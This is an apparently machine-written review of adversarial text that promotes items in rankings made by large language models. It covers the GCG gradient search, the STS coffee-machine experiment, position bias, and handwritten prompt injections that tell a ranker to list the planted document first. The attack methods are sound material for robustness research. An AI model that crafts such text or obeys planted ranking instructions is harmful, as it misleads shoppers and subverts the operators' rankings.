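# Adversarial text optimised to promote an item in rankings made by large language models

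## How a language model ranks a list, and what a seller can change

Adversarial rank promotion means writing text to move a chosen item up a list that a machine orders. Increasingly, that machine is a large language model (LLM), a program that learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Shops, search engines and recommendation services use LLMs to rank products, documents and search results. An LLM ranker takes a query and a set of candidate items and returns the items in order of preference. The item texts come from people who benefit from a high ranking. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) call editing one's own content so that an LLM-driven service shows it more prominently "generative engine optimisation".

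Much of that is ordinary copywriting. It becomes adversarial when someone runs a computer search for wording that raises the rank of one particular item, the target item. The resulting wording is called optimised text, or a suffix if it comes at the end of a description.

### From a query to a ranked answer

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, built a small example that later researchers have reused many times. A shopper asks for an affordable coffee machine, and a retrieval system searches a catalogue or the web for pages that seem relevant. This stage has to use little computation per page because it covers the whole collection. A common choice is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. In the example, the system returns ten fictitious coffee machines.

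Software then assembles a prompt, the text that the LLM will continue. It opens with a system prompt, in which the operator asks for a numbered list of recommendations. Ten lines of product data follow, one per machine, with fields such as name, description, price, rating and capacity. The shopper's request comes last. The LLM answers with a numbered list that includes a few words about each machine. Kumar and Lakkaraju rank the products by where each name first occurs in the answer. They give any machine that the answer omits a rank below tenth.

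One of the ten, the "ColdBrew Master", costs $199, and the model almost never recommends it to a shopper who wants something affordable. The operator controls the system prompt, the order of the lines and the choice of model, the shopper writes the query, and competitors control the other nine product lines. That leaves the maker with the product's own page, which Kumar and Lakkaraju call the only component the vendor can control. Their attack, Strategic Text Sequence (STS), adds a string to one field of that page. Nimase and colleagues set much the same limit, allowing an attacker to append to the target's description or rewrite it, but to change nothing else.

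The example assumes that retrieval has already put the target on the list. A suffix that would win the final ranking does not help if the page never reaches that stage, and adding text to a page could affect whether it is retrieved. Nimase and colleagues did not test a retrieval stage either, so most of the evidence concerns items that have already reached the final ten or so.

### Four ways to get a ranking out of a model

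The coffee-machine prompt puts all the candidates before the model at once. Engineers have three other ways of doing it.

In pointwise ranking, the model receives the query and a single item and returns a score, so ranking ten items takes ten calls. One way to get the score is to ask the model whether the item is relevant and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". *Beyond Reproducibility*, a 2025 study of reranking efficiency, notes that this method requires the model's internal scores for those two words, which rules out closed models that do not release them. Cross-encoders, an older kind of ranking model usually much smaller than an LLM, also work pointwise, scoring each query and item pair separately.

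In pairwise ranking, the model compares two items at a time and picks the one that fits the query better. The number of pairs grows with the square of the list length, as *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Ten items make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so engineers sample pairs or use a sorting algorithm that skips most of them.

The coffee-machine example uses listwise ranking. Its main advantage, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model*, is that the model can attend to all the candidates while it decides their relative positions. The operator can let the model write out the whole order, or can sort the items by the probabilities the model assigns to their labels at the first step of its answer. Long lists do not fit into one prompt, so Sun, Yan and colleagues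 (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, ranked a hundred passages by sliding a window of twenty from the bottom of the list to the top in steps of ten.

In setwise ranking, the model sees a handful of items and picks only the best one, and a sorting procedure such as heapsort builds the ranking from many such choices. With sets of four, three calls find the best of ten items if each winner goes into the next set with three new ones. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, say this format best balances quality and efficiency, but the formats also differ in how easily planted text can change the ranking. Nearly all gradient-search attacks on product rankings target listwise rankers.

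### Why the order of the list matters

Candidates such as the ten machines have no natural order, but a prompt has to list them one after another. Most LLMs process each word using the words before it and their positions, so the same description can count for more in ninth place than in second.

*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how the order of passages in a prompt can affect their ranking, using the query "what are shrews?" and three passages. Passage 1 is about cats that hunt shrews, passage 2 explains what shrews are, and passage 3 is about how they find prey. The right order is 2, 3, 1. A model that makes poor use of the middle of its input might return 3, 1, 2, putting the best passage last. Swapping passages 1 and 3 in the prompt may produce a different mistake.

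Input order has a large effect on real rankers. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) gave three open models the same 25 films or books in twenty shuffled orders. The rankings were taken from the models' probabilities, without random sampling, so any difference had to come from the input order. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average tau ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. At a tau of 0.6, two rankings order a fifth of all pairs differently, which for 25 items is 60 pairs out of 300.

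Which list positions are at a disadvantage depends on the model. In Bito and colleagues' test of Llama-3.2-3B, items near the start of the list reached the top five less often than items near the end. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found the reverse in models fine-tuned for ranking, which did worse when the relevant passage came late. They suspect two causes. Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, tends to fade with distance and to favour the first tokens. The training data also mostly has relevant passages near the top. Another contributor they mention is that when a model omits some passages from its ranking, the software usually adds them at the end in their input order.

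One way to reduce the effect of list order is to shuffle the list several times and combine the model's rankings. Tang and colleagues choose the ranking that disagrees with the shuffled results on the fewest pairs of items. With twenty shuffles, GPT-4's agreement with the correct order when sorting arithmetic expressions rose from 83.5 to 89.6 out of 100, but this took twenty times as many calls to the model.

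Order bias can be mistaken for the effect of an attack. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier evaluations for always placing the target last in the input. They shuffle the candidates for every run instead. Nimase and colleagues rank each list in ten random orders and take the target's median rank.

### Tokens, loss, gradients and perplexity

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "a cup of", the token "coffee" might get 0.4 and "gravel" 0.00001. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

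$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid \mathbf{x})=\prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t\mid \mathbf{x},\,y_{<t})$$

Here **x** is the prompt, **y** is a continuation of *m* tokens, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens of the continuation before position *t*.

Suppose the ColdBrew Master's name splits into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95 at the start of its list. The probability that the list starts with the full name is then about 0.017. It is low mainly because the first token is unlikely. Once the model has produced that token, it is very likely to finish the name.

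Cross-entropy loss expresses the same thing as a quantity to push down. It is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid \mathbf{x},\,y_{<t})$$

For the three tokens the loss is 1.36. If a change in the machine's description lifts the first probability from 0.02 to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.28. Xing and colleagues adjust the text to minimise this loss for the target product's name, and Kumar and Lakkaraju do the same for the name with "1." in front. The model stays fixed in both attacks. Qiao and colleagues describe training legitimate rankers by adjusting the model on fixed text, using a loss of the same form (summed over the tokens rather than averaged) with the correct order of the passages as the continuation.

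The loss is a stand-in for rank. Rank changes only in whole places, so most small edits leave it unchanged. The loss falls from 1.36 to 1.22 when the first probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, and a search needs small changes like this to guide it. But the loss concerns only first place, so it does not distinguish an edit that would lift the item from ninth to fifth from one that would leave it in ninth.

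The model turns each token into a row of numbers, and the loss depends smoothly on those numbers. The gradient is the set of slopes, one for each number. If a slope is −0.2, raising that number by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network computes every slope, so attackers don't have to test all of the roughly three million single-token swaps possible with a 30-token suffix and a 100,000-token vocabulary. But the slopes hold only for very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so attackers use the gradient to shortlist swaps and then compute the true loss for each.

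Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token in an item's description a probability of one in ten, the description's perplexity is 10. If it gives every token one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000, and the text is probably gibberish. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. The attacker's loss is also a cross-entropy, but it is computed on the ranker's answer rather than the item's description, so the loss can fall while the description's perplexity rises.

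### What the attacker knows

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the numerical values set during training. A white-box attack uses the ranker's weights and can compute gradients, so it needs a model whose developer has published the weights, such as Meta's Llama. A black-box attack has no access to the weights and can at most submit inputs and read the resulting rankings, so it can work against a commercial service.

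Nimase and colleagues distinguish access to a model's weights from knowledge of the deployed prompt. A seller may know that a shop runs Llama-3.1-8B and have a copy of the model. The seller can then test how the model responds to any prompt, but still may not know the shop's system prompt, the layout of the product lines or the wording around the query. Testing optimised text under a ranking prompt that was not used to optimise it is called prompt transfer.

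| Attacker's position | Ranker's weights | Deployed ranking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full insider | known | known |
| Copy of an open model at home | known | unknown |
| Customer who can send queries | unknown | unseen, but every returned ranking depends on it |
| Writer with no feedback | unknown | unknown |

The position in the third row is stronger than it looks, because a seller who tries a wording on the live system and checks the new rank has tested it against the real prompt without seeing that prompt. Nimase and colleagues tested attackers in the lower three positions but not the full insider. They say an attack from that position would be the direct test of their results on prompt transfer.

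### Rank manipulation before language models

Early search engines relied heavily on how often the query's words occurred in a page, so spammers filled their pages with those words. According to *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, this worked on early systems, but simple filters could often detect it. The practice is a form of black-hat search engine optimisation. The contest between spammers and search engines was already an established research field when neural networks took over part of the ranking.

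Neural rankers judge relevance by meaning as well as by shared words, and attackers moved to subtler edits. *PRADA* (2022), by Wu and colleagues, replaces important words in a document with synonyms. The attacker doesn't have the ranker's weights, so he trains a surrogate to imitate the ranker, using the rankings it returns, and develops the attack on that surrogate. Other attacks add a few odd tokens to the start of a document. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023), Chen, He and colleagues criticised such edits for leaving bad grammar or incoherent fragments, and worked with whole sentences instead. Their method, IDEM, uses a text-generating model called BART to write sentences of at most twelve words that connect the query to the document. It tries each candidate sentence at every position in the document and keeps the combination with the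 best joint score for coherence and relevance. In their example, a document rises from 88th place to 9th and still reads smoothly. Simply pasting the query at the start of a document also improved its ranking notably, but raised perplexity by about 8 to 17 points.

### What changed when the ranker could follow instructions

The neural rankers in those attacks gave each document a score, and planted text could only raise the score of its own document. An LLM ranker is a general-purpose model trained to follow written instructions. It receives the operator's instructions, the shopper's query and the ten sellers' texts as one sequence of tokens. The operator can mark the sections with labels and brackets, but the model may still treat a sentence inside a product description as an instruction. Planting such a sentence is a form of prompt injection.

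Yin and colleagues study two handwritten versions that Qian and colleagues devised in 2025. One replaces the task with an instruction to output the planted document as the most relevant. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the planted document fits. Neither requires a search for the wording, whereas an algorithm finds the wording of optimised text, though it could also produce an instruction. The listwise format increases the exposure because all the sellers' texts are in the same input, so one seller's text can affect how the model treats the whole list.

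Injected prompt words can also affect at least one older ranker. Nimase and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which such words inflated the scores of monoT5, a pointwise neural ranker that takes its input as a textual prompt. The injected words had no effect on BM25, which only counts words.

### Better text and exploited errors

Kumar and Lakkaraju found that unreadable strings reliably raised a product's ranking. Yin and colleagues describe this result as evidence of a robustness gap, meaning a difference between how a ranker behaves on ordinary item text and how it behaves on text chosen to make it make mistakes.

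Many edits raise an item's rank without exploiting any error by the model. If a coffee machine's listing omits its capacity, the maker can add that it brews twelve cups. That gives a shopper with a large family a reason to prefer it, so the ranker should move it up. The string added to the ColdBrew Master's listing clearly does exploit an error. The shopper asks for something affordable, and the model ranks the machine first even though its price is still $199 and the string gives no reason to think it is cheap.

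Many real edits fall between these. If a seller lies about the price, a ranker that relies on the stated price has still ordered the texts correctly, and the error comes from not checking the facts. Unsupported praise is harder to classify, because a person might discount it entirely or might take it as weak evidence of a decent product. Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that only human judges could settle whether the quotations and statistics in their rewritten descriptions add relevance for a reader, and they did not run that study. So a gain in rank does not by itself show that the ranker made a mistake. The evidence of a mistake is strongest when the query sets a checkable criterion, such as price, and the edit does not change the relevant fact.

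The comparison also needs a fair baseline, because these rankers are inconsistent even on ordinary text. Bito and colleagues found that 15 to 21 per cent of pairs switched order on average without any attack. Nimase and colleagues control for this by presenting the clean and edited lists to the ranker in the same ten orders, so that only the target's text differs.

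## Gradient search for a text that puts one item first

STS sets a target for the start of the model's answer, a numbered list with the seller's product on the first line, then searches for product text that makes the model likely to write it. The search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), was introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) as a way to make models answer harmful requests they were trained to refuse.

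### A loss for first place

For the ColdBrew Master, the desired answer starts with "1. ColdBrew Master". Kumar and Lakkaraju minimise the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{s})$ of this target string, where **s** is the added text, the only part of the prompt that the search can change.

Suppose the model is certain to open with "1.", and the name splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.9 and 0.8. Averaged over the name alone, the loss is

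$$\frac{-\ln 0.02-\ln 0.9-\ln 0.8}{3}=\frac{3.91+0.11+0.22}{3}=1.41$$

The chance that the model writes the whole string is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.4 per cent. If new wording raises the first probability to 0.30, the loss falls to 0.51 and the chance of the whole string rises to 21.6 per cent.

Because of the logarithm, the least likely token dominates the loss. Raising the first probability from 0.02 to 0.03 lowers the loss by 0.135, while raising the second from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by only 0.004. The search therefore lowers the loss most by changing which of the ten products the model picks.

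Zou and colleagues use the sum of the logarithms instead of the mean, which gives 4.24 and 1.53 in this example. For a fixed target string, the choice doesn't affect which of two texts has the lower loss, because the sum is the mean times the number of tokens in the string.

The same three probabilities could also occur when the product already leads the list. Suppose "1." has a probability of 0.02 because the model usually opens with a greeting, and the name then follows with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The loss is still 1.41, but the search would mostly be working to remove the greeting. This is a realistic possibility, since the sample answer that Kumar and Lakkaraju print opens with a friendly sentence before the numbered list, which has the ColdBrew Master on top. Their measure orders products by where each name first occurs, so the attack counted as a success even though the answer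 did not begin with the target string. To tell whether the product moved, one has to check the ranking in the finished answer.

The target string covers only the opening of the answer because a model that starts an answer in a certain way tends to continue in the same way. Zou and colleagues relied on this too, but they warn against short targets. If the target is only the first token, the search may find text that produces it by distracting the model from the request. In a ranking, any numbered list would satisfy a target of "1.", so the target has to include the product's name. Since the loss depends only on first place, an attack that scrambled the rest of the list would score as well as one that left it in order.

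### How GCG chooses a swap

The search needs some text to start from, and Kumar and Lakkaraju use a row of asterisks as placeholder tokens. GCG then repeats the following steps, as Zou and colleagues set them out:

1. Run the model on the full prompt with the target string attached, compute the loss, and run one backward pass to get the gradient for every position in the added text.
2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens whose gradient entries promise the largest fall in the loss.
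3. Draw *B* candidate texts at random from these shortlists. Each candidate differs from the current text by a single token.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Replace the current text with the candidate that has the lowest loss, and begin again.

Step 1 requires a gradient with respect to tokens, which are discrete. GCG therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model converts this vector into the token's row of numbers, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry, including the zeros.

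Those slopes give an estimate for every possible swap. Replacing token *a* with token *b* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If *g* is the gradient at that position, the estimated new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}\approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}+g_b-g_a$$

The term *g*<sub>a</sub> is the same for every replacement at a given position, so GCG can shortlist the tokens with the most negative *g*<sub>b</sub>.

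An invented case shows why step 4 is necessary. Suppose the current loss is 1.41, the current token has a slope of 0.1, and the vocabulary offers four replacements:

| Replacement | Slope | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| C | −0.3 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.51 | not tested |

With *k* set to 3, the shortlist is A, B and C. The gradient ranks A first, but testing all three shows that A increases the loss and B gives the lowest loss, so B goes into the text.

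The estimates go wrong because the slope gives the effect of blending 1 per cent of the new token into the old one, while a real text can only contain whole tokens. Over a full swap, the slope may flatten or change sign. The swap can also change how the model processes the words that come after it. Such estimates are called first-order because they use the slope and ignore the curvature.

GCG makes only one swap per iteration because two swaps that help separately may hurt together. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the text stays the same, so the algorithm computes a new gradient after every swap.

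Shortlisting greatly reduces computation. Zou and colleagues compared search methods using 20 adjustable tokens, a *k* of 256, a *B* of 512 and 500 iterations. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token text allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. The shortlists cut this to 5,120, and GCG tests 512 of those in each iteration. The full 500 iterations require 256,000 candidate evaluations, fewer than trying every swap once.

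GCG's predecessor, AutoPrompt, also shortlists swaps by gradient and tests them, but it considers swaps at only one position in each iteration, whereas GCG draws candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per iteration and measured how often each could make a model output a prescribed string exactly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded with 57 per cent of the strings and AutoPrompt with 3 per cent. On Vicuna-7B, another open model, the figures were 88 and 25 per cent. STS similarly tries to make a model produce a particular string.

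Kumar and Lakkaraju describe GCG in one sentence as picking a random token and replacing it with one of the top *k*. They leave out the step of testing the candidates, which takes most of the computation in Zou and colleagues' version.

Even with the test, the loss sometimes rises, because the published algorithm moves to the best candidate in the batch whether or not it improves on the current text. GCG draws the candidates at random, so two runs on the same product can end with different texts. The loss depends only on the ranker's answer and doesn't penalise nonsense, so the text GCG finds is usually unreadable.

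### Two coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju tried the method on two of their ten fictitious coffee machines, with Llama-2 as the ranker. One was the ColdBrew Master, which costs $199. The other was the QuickBrew Express, which costs $89 and usually ranks second. They included the cheaper machine to address the objection that shoppers looking for something cheap would not buy a $199 machine even if the model recommended it first. A seller would more plausibly benefit from moving the QuickBrew Express from second to first.

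GCG ran for 2,000 iterations for each coffee machine. The ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first within 100 iterations. The QuickBrew Express dropped in the ranking for a few iterations at the start, but became the top recommendation after about 1,000 and stayed there for the rest of the run.

It seems odd that the product that started lower in the ranking reached first place ten times faster. This may be partly because the loss depends on the probability of being named first, and a product that is reliably second can have almost no chance of that. The QuickBrew Express never came first in 200 answers to the unaltered prompt, which is consistent with a true probability anywhere below about 1.5 per cent. The two machines may therefore have started with similar probabilities of being named first. The difference in speed could also be due to chance, since the comparison rests on one search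 per machine.

To test how reliably the added text promoted a product, Kumar and Lakkaraju generated 200 answers with it and 200 without it, keeping the products in the same order. The answers varied because of the model's random choice of words. Each machine was much more likely to be the top recommendation with the text than without it.

The sample answer recommends three machines: the ColdBrew Master at $199, the SingleServe Wonder at $59 and the Grind&Brew Plus at $349. It omits the FrenchPress Classic, which is in the catalogue at $29, and closes by calling the ColdBrew Master relatively inexpensive. The adversarial text therefore affected the rest of the list as well as the promoted product's place in it, and the model gave the shopper a false justification for its choice.

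Kumar and Lakkaraju attribute the ColdBrew Master's usual absence to its price. The $349 machine in the sample answer makes that a little less certain, unless the added text had disrupted the model's handling of prices. Position in the prompt may also matter, because the catalogue file lists the machines in order of rising price, according to a copy of the released code's documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms. If the prompt kept that order, the expensive machines came late in it, and the model could have omitted them for either reason. Position cannot be the whole explanation, because Kumar and Lakkaraju also ran 200 evaluations with the products in random order, and the target still did not appear in the recommendations until they added the text.

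### When the products change places

A shop's software may list the same ten products in a different order for every query, so Kumar and Lakkaraju tested whether the text they had tuned on a fixed order also worked on shuffled lists. In each of 200 evaluations, they put the products in a random order and ran the model with and without the added text. They counted an advantage if the target product ranked higher with the text, and a disadvantage if it ranked lower.

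The text raised the ColdBrew Master's rank in about 40 per cent of evaluations, made no difference in about 60 per cent, and lowered the rank in only a tiny fraction. It raised and lowered the QuickBrew Express's rank about equally often, so there was no net benefit.

The two results differ less than they appear to, because the ColdBrew Master could hardly drop in rank. Without the added text it was usually missing from the answer, which counts as the worst possible rank. In those cases any effect of the text, even a haphazard one, could only be an advantage or no change. The QuickBrew Express started near second place and could drop a long way, so it better shows what happens when text tuned on one product order is used with another. The 40 per cent also includes every improvement, so a rise from unlisted to fifth counts the same as a rise to first.

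The equal numbers of advantages and disadvantages for the QuickBrew Express could mean that the added text helps a great deal in some orders of the product list and does harm in others. Or the text could do very little, and the model's random choice of words could be moving the product up and down. Comparing two runs without the added text, on the same shuffled lists, would show how much movement to expect from chance alone.

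When the products stay in a fixed order, the search overfits to that order. The same competitors always precede the target, and GCG tests every token swap in that context, so a swap can lower the loss because of the particular product in the line above. Shuffling the list changes which products come before the target and how many there are, so the same added tokens have a different effect inside the model.

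Kumar and Lakkaraju's remedy was to shuffle the list during the search as well. At each iteration they draw a new random order and choose the swap for that order. The aim is then to lower the average loss over all orders:

$$\min_{\mathbf{s}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{s};\pi)\big]$$

where *π* is a random order of the ten products. An iteration costs no more than before, because it still involves only one order. The drawback is that each decision depends on a single sample. Suppose the current loss is 1.4 in both of two orders. Swap A lowers it to 0.5 in the first order but raises it to 2.0 in the second, while swap B lowers it to 1.0 in both. B is better on average, at 1.0 against 1.25, but an iteration that happens to draw the first order will choose A. A later iteration with a different order can undo the mistake. Over many iterations, the swaps most likely to last are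 those that work in most orders.

Zou and colleagues had a similar problem, since they wanted one suffix that worked for many requests. They limited the size of each request's gradient so that none dominated, then added up the losses and gradients over all the requests before choosing a swap. They also found it better to start with one request and add another only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. For a ranking, adding up losses in this way would mean testing every candidate on several orders at each iteration. The search would be less likely to choose swap A, but each iteration would take several times as much computation.

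Kumar and Lakkaraju report that drawing one order at a time significantly increased the share of shuffled evaluations in which the text helped, for both machines. Drops in rank became negligible for the ColdBrew Master and much rarer for the QuickBrew Express. The second result is more convincing because the QuickBrew Express started high enough in the ranking to drop.

Most likely, none of the 200 orders in the test had come up during the search, because ten products can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways and 2,000 iterations cover less than 0.1% of them. So the improvement cannot come from memorised orders, and the search must have found text that works across many arrangements of these ten products.

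Shuffling the products makes the text robust only to changes in their order. The system prompt, the shopper's request, the competing products and the model were the same in the search and in the test, so this attacker is a full insider in the terms used earlier. Nimase and colleagues ran the released code on Llama-3.1-8B, again with shuffling but for only 500 iterations. The resulting text moved its targets up by an average of about a tenth of a place in lists of ten when tested with a prompt it had not been tuned on.

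### What two products can establish

One example is enough to show that text on a product page can make an LLM recommend a $199 machine first to a shopper who wants something affordable, and the experiment provides one for Llama-2. It also shows that the attack can depend on the order of the list, and that an attacker can reduce this dependence without a longer search.

The 200 evaluations estimate how often one text, from one run of a random search, works in one catalogue with one query. If the text helped in 40 per cent of them, sampling error puts its true rate between about 33 and 47 per cent. Another thousand evaluations would narrow that range, but they would not show how often such an attack would work for other products, such as blenders or books.

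The two machines are also not independent tests. They appear in the same list, compete with mostly the same products and are ranked for the same query, so a peculiarity of the catalogue would affect both. In their benchmark, Nimase and colleagues address this by resampling whole lists when they calculate margins of error, instead of treating each target as a separate observation. This can't be done with a single list, so the variation between catalogues remains unknown.

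Results can vary widely between collections of products. Nimase and colleagues ran the same black-box search on several collections. On one, it moved targets up by an average of 32 per cent of the length of the list, but on the three catalogues released with STS the average was only 5 per cent. The released data include more than the coffee machines used in the original experiment. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) reuse the data and the target string "1. [product name]" in *StealthRank*, and also mention books and cameras.

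The coffee-machine experiment also lacks a comparison with simpler text. Kumar and Lakkaraju compared each altered listing with the unaltered one, so their results show the total effect of the added text, but not how much of it a plain sentence of praise, or a random string of the same length, would have achieved without any search. It would be surprising if a random string had put the ColdBrew Master first so consistently, but a well-written sentence might have come close for the QuickBrew Express, which needed to gain only one place.

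The results also cover only one model, Llama-2. Kumar and Lakkaraju note that text found by GCG has carried over from open models to closed ones such as GPT-4, but their evidence is Zou and colleagues' work on harmful requests. The released code can tune product text on Llama and Vicuna and test it on GPT-3.5, but the paper reports no such experiments.

Kumar and Lakkaraju posted the paper as a preprint in April 2024 and revised it that September. A search found no later journal or conference version, and Nimase and colleagues still cite the preprint in 2026.

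## Why the resulting text is unreadable

GCG's search rarely ends on a readable sentence, because it has no penalty for nonsense and sentences are extremely rare among the texts it can choose from. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 30-token suffix has 32,000<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>135</sup>, possible values.

Perplexity gives a rough idea of how many of those are readable. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured an average perplexity of about 60 for natural-language prompts on Llama-2-7B. This is equivalent to choosing among 60 equally likely tokens at every position, so there are about 60<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>53</sup>, texts as predictable as those prompts. On this estimate, about one suffix in 10<sup>82</sup> is readable.

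### Swapping one token at a time

GCG swaps one token at a time rather than drawing suffixes at random, which makes sentences even harder to reach. To get from "a cup of coffee" to "two cups of coffee", it has to pass through "two cup of coffee" or "a cups of coffee". It takes that step only if the ungrammatical version has the lowest loss in its batch. STS also starts from a row of asterisks, so there is no sentence to preserve. For a sentence to form, thirty tokens would have to fit together, but the search picks each one for its effect on the ranker's answer.

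Starting from readable text doesn't guarantee a readable result. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started GCG from fluent prompts written by GPT-4, and the search still typically returned unintelligible ones. But when Tang and colleagues ran a version of StealthRank that used only the ranking loss, also starting from text written by a language model, the final text had a perplexity of only 60. StealthRank adjusts a continuous version of the text in small steps, which may keep it closer to its starting point than GCG's whole-token swaps do.

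Xing and colleagues tested the effect of the missing language term most directly, by removing the readability part of the loss that RAF uses to choose each token. The perplexity of the description and added text together rose from 14 to 75. The attack also weakened, with the target's average rank worsening from 3.7 to 5.0, and the search had trouble settling on a token. In that algorithm, at least, the nonsense is a by-product that doesn't strengthen the attack. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite when imitating the effect of an existing prompt, where a penalty for unlikely wording made the imitation worse in about 70 per cent of cases.

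The string that Kumar and Lakkaraju print for the ColdBrew Master mixes unconnected English words with word fragments, a Roman numeral, a German article and unmatched punctuation. Such mixtures are common because the model's vocabulary covers many languages as well as programming code. Melamed and colleagues removed every Llama token that did not occur in a collection of English text, about 15,000 of the 32,000. Searches over the remaining tokens produced prompts that had fewer special characters and imitated the originals about as well as before, so the removed tokens were not essential to the effect.

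### Two very different sets of perplexity figures

Tang and colleagues report average perplexities for STS between about 1,700 and 196,000, depending on the ranker and the product collection. Xing and colleagues report 26 to 240. Both teams used 30-token suffixes, but Tang and colleagues scored the suffix alone, while Xing and colleagues scored it together with the product description.

Perplexity is the exponential of an average logarithm, so a combined text has the weighted geometric mean of the two perplexities:

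$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{all}}=\mathrm{PPL}_{d}^{\,n_d/(n_d+n_s)}\cdot \mathrm{PPL}_{s}^{\,n_s/(n_d+n_s)}$$

Here *d* is the description, *s* is the suffix and the *n*'s are their lengths in tokens. If a description with a perplexity of 10 precedes a suffix of equal length with a perplexity of 10,000, the combined text has a perplexity of √(10 × 10,000), or about 316. If the description is three times as long as the suffix, the combined perplexity drops to about 56, although the suffix is just as garbled.

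The coffee machines can be used to check whether averaging can explain the gap. The last column of the table below shows how long the description would have to be for the two teams' figures to agree, assuming the description has a perplexity of 10.

| Ranker | Suffix alone (Tang and colleagues) | Description and suffix (Xing and colleagues) | Description length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,206 | 151 | 30 tokens |
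| Mistral-7B | 16,571 | 240 | 40 tokens |
| DeepSeek-7B | 22,223 | 167 | 52 tokens |
| Vicuna-7B | 126,937 | 198 | 65 tokens |

Those lengths are plausible for a short product listing. They should be the same for all four rankers because the machines are the same, but the teams ran separate searches, and Xing and colleagues don't name the model they used to compute perplexity.

The lowest combined perplexity, 26, for books with Vicuna as the ranker, is too low for averaging to explain. Tang and colleagues give a perplexity of 163,881 for the suffix alone, so the description would have to be about 270 tokens long to bring the average down to 26. The figures for the other three rankers in the same category imply descriptions of 43 to 62 tokens. Even if the scoring model predicted a 60-token description perfectly, the combined perplexity would be 55. Either the suffixes in that set of runs were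 much less strange, or the figure of 26 is wrong.

Both sets of results also contain suspicious repetitions. In Tang and colleagues' appendix, laptops and cameras have identical STS perplexities, as do lipsticks and coffee machines, to two decimal places and for all four rankers. Xing and colleagues report a perplexity of 151.27 for two combinations of ranker and product. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude. Both sets show that STS text is far from ordinary English, and the difference between them matters mainly for perplexity filters, which can score either a whole listing or part of it.

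A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text. Tang and colleagues scored every suffix with Vicuna, and some suffixes optimised against Vicuna itself exceeded that figure. This is possible because Vicuna puts most of its probability on plausible continuations and leaves very little for other tokens. Cherepanova and Zou found the same with prompts that GCG had optimised on Llama-2-7B. These had a perplexity of about 124,000, compared with 105,000 for random tokens, so by this measure they looked no more like language than random tokens did.

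Suffixes optimised on Llama-3.1 may have much lower figures partly because they were scored with Vicuna. Llama-3.1 has a larger vocabulary than Vicuna, so Vicuna splits some Llama-3.1 tokens into several pieces, and the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict.

### What the nonsense does inside a model

Random tokens and optimised text can have the same perplexity but very different effects. Cherepanova and Zou note that a language model typically answers a random string by saying that it makes no sense. The strings that GCG finds can make the same model write a particular sentence, so something in them must affect the output. Four studies have tried to identify what it is, but none of them looked at ranking.

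Melamed and colleagues searched for garbled prompts that do the same job as ordinary ones. They took 100 instructions, such as a request to describe how stars form, and had Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each. GCG then looked for a new prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the match between the original prompt *p*\* and the new prompt *p* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

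$$d(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(a\mid p^*)-\log P(a\mid p)\big]$$

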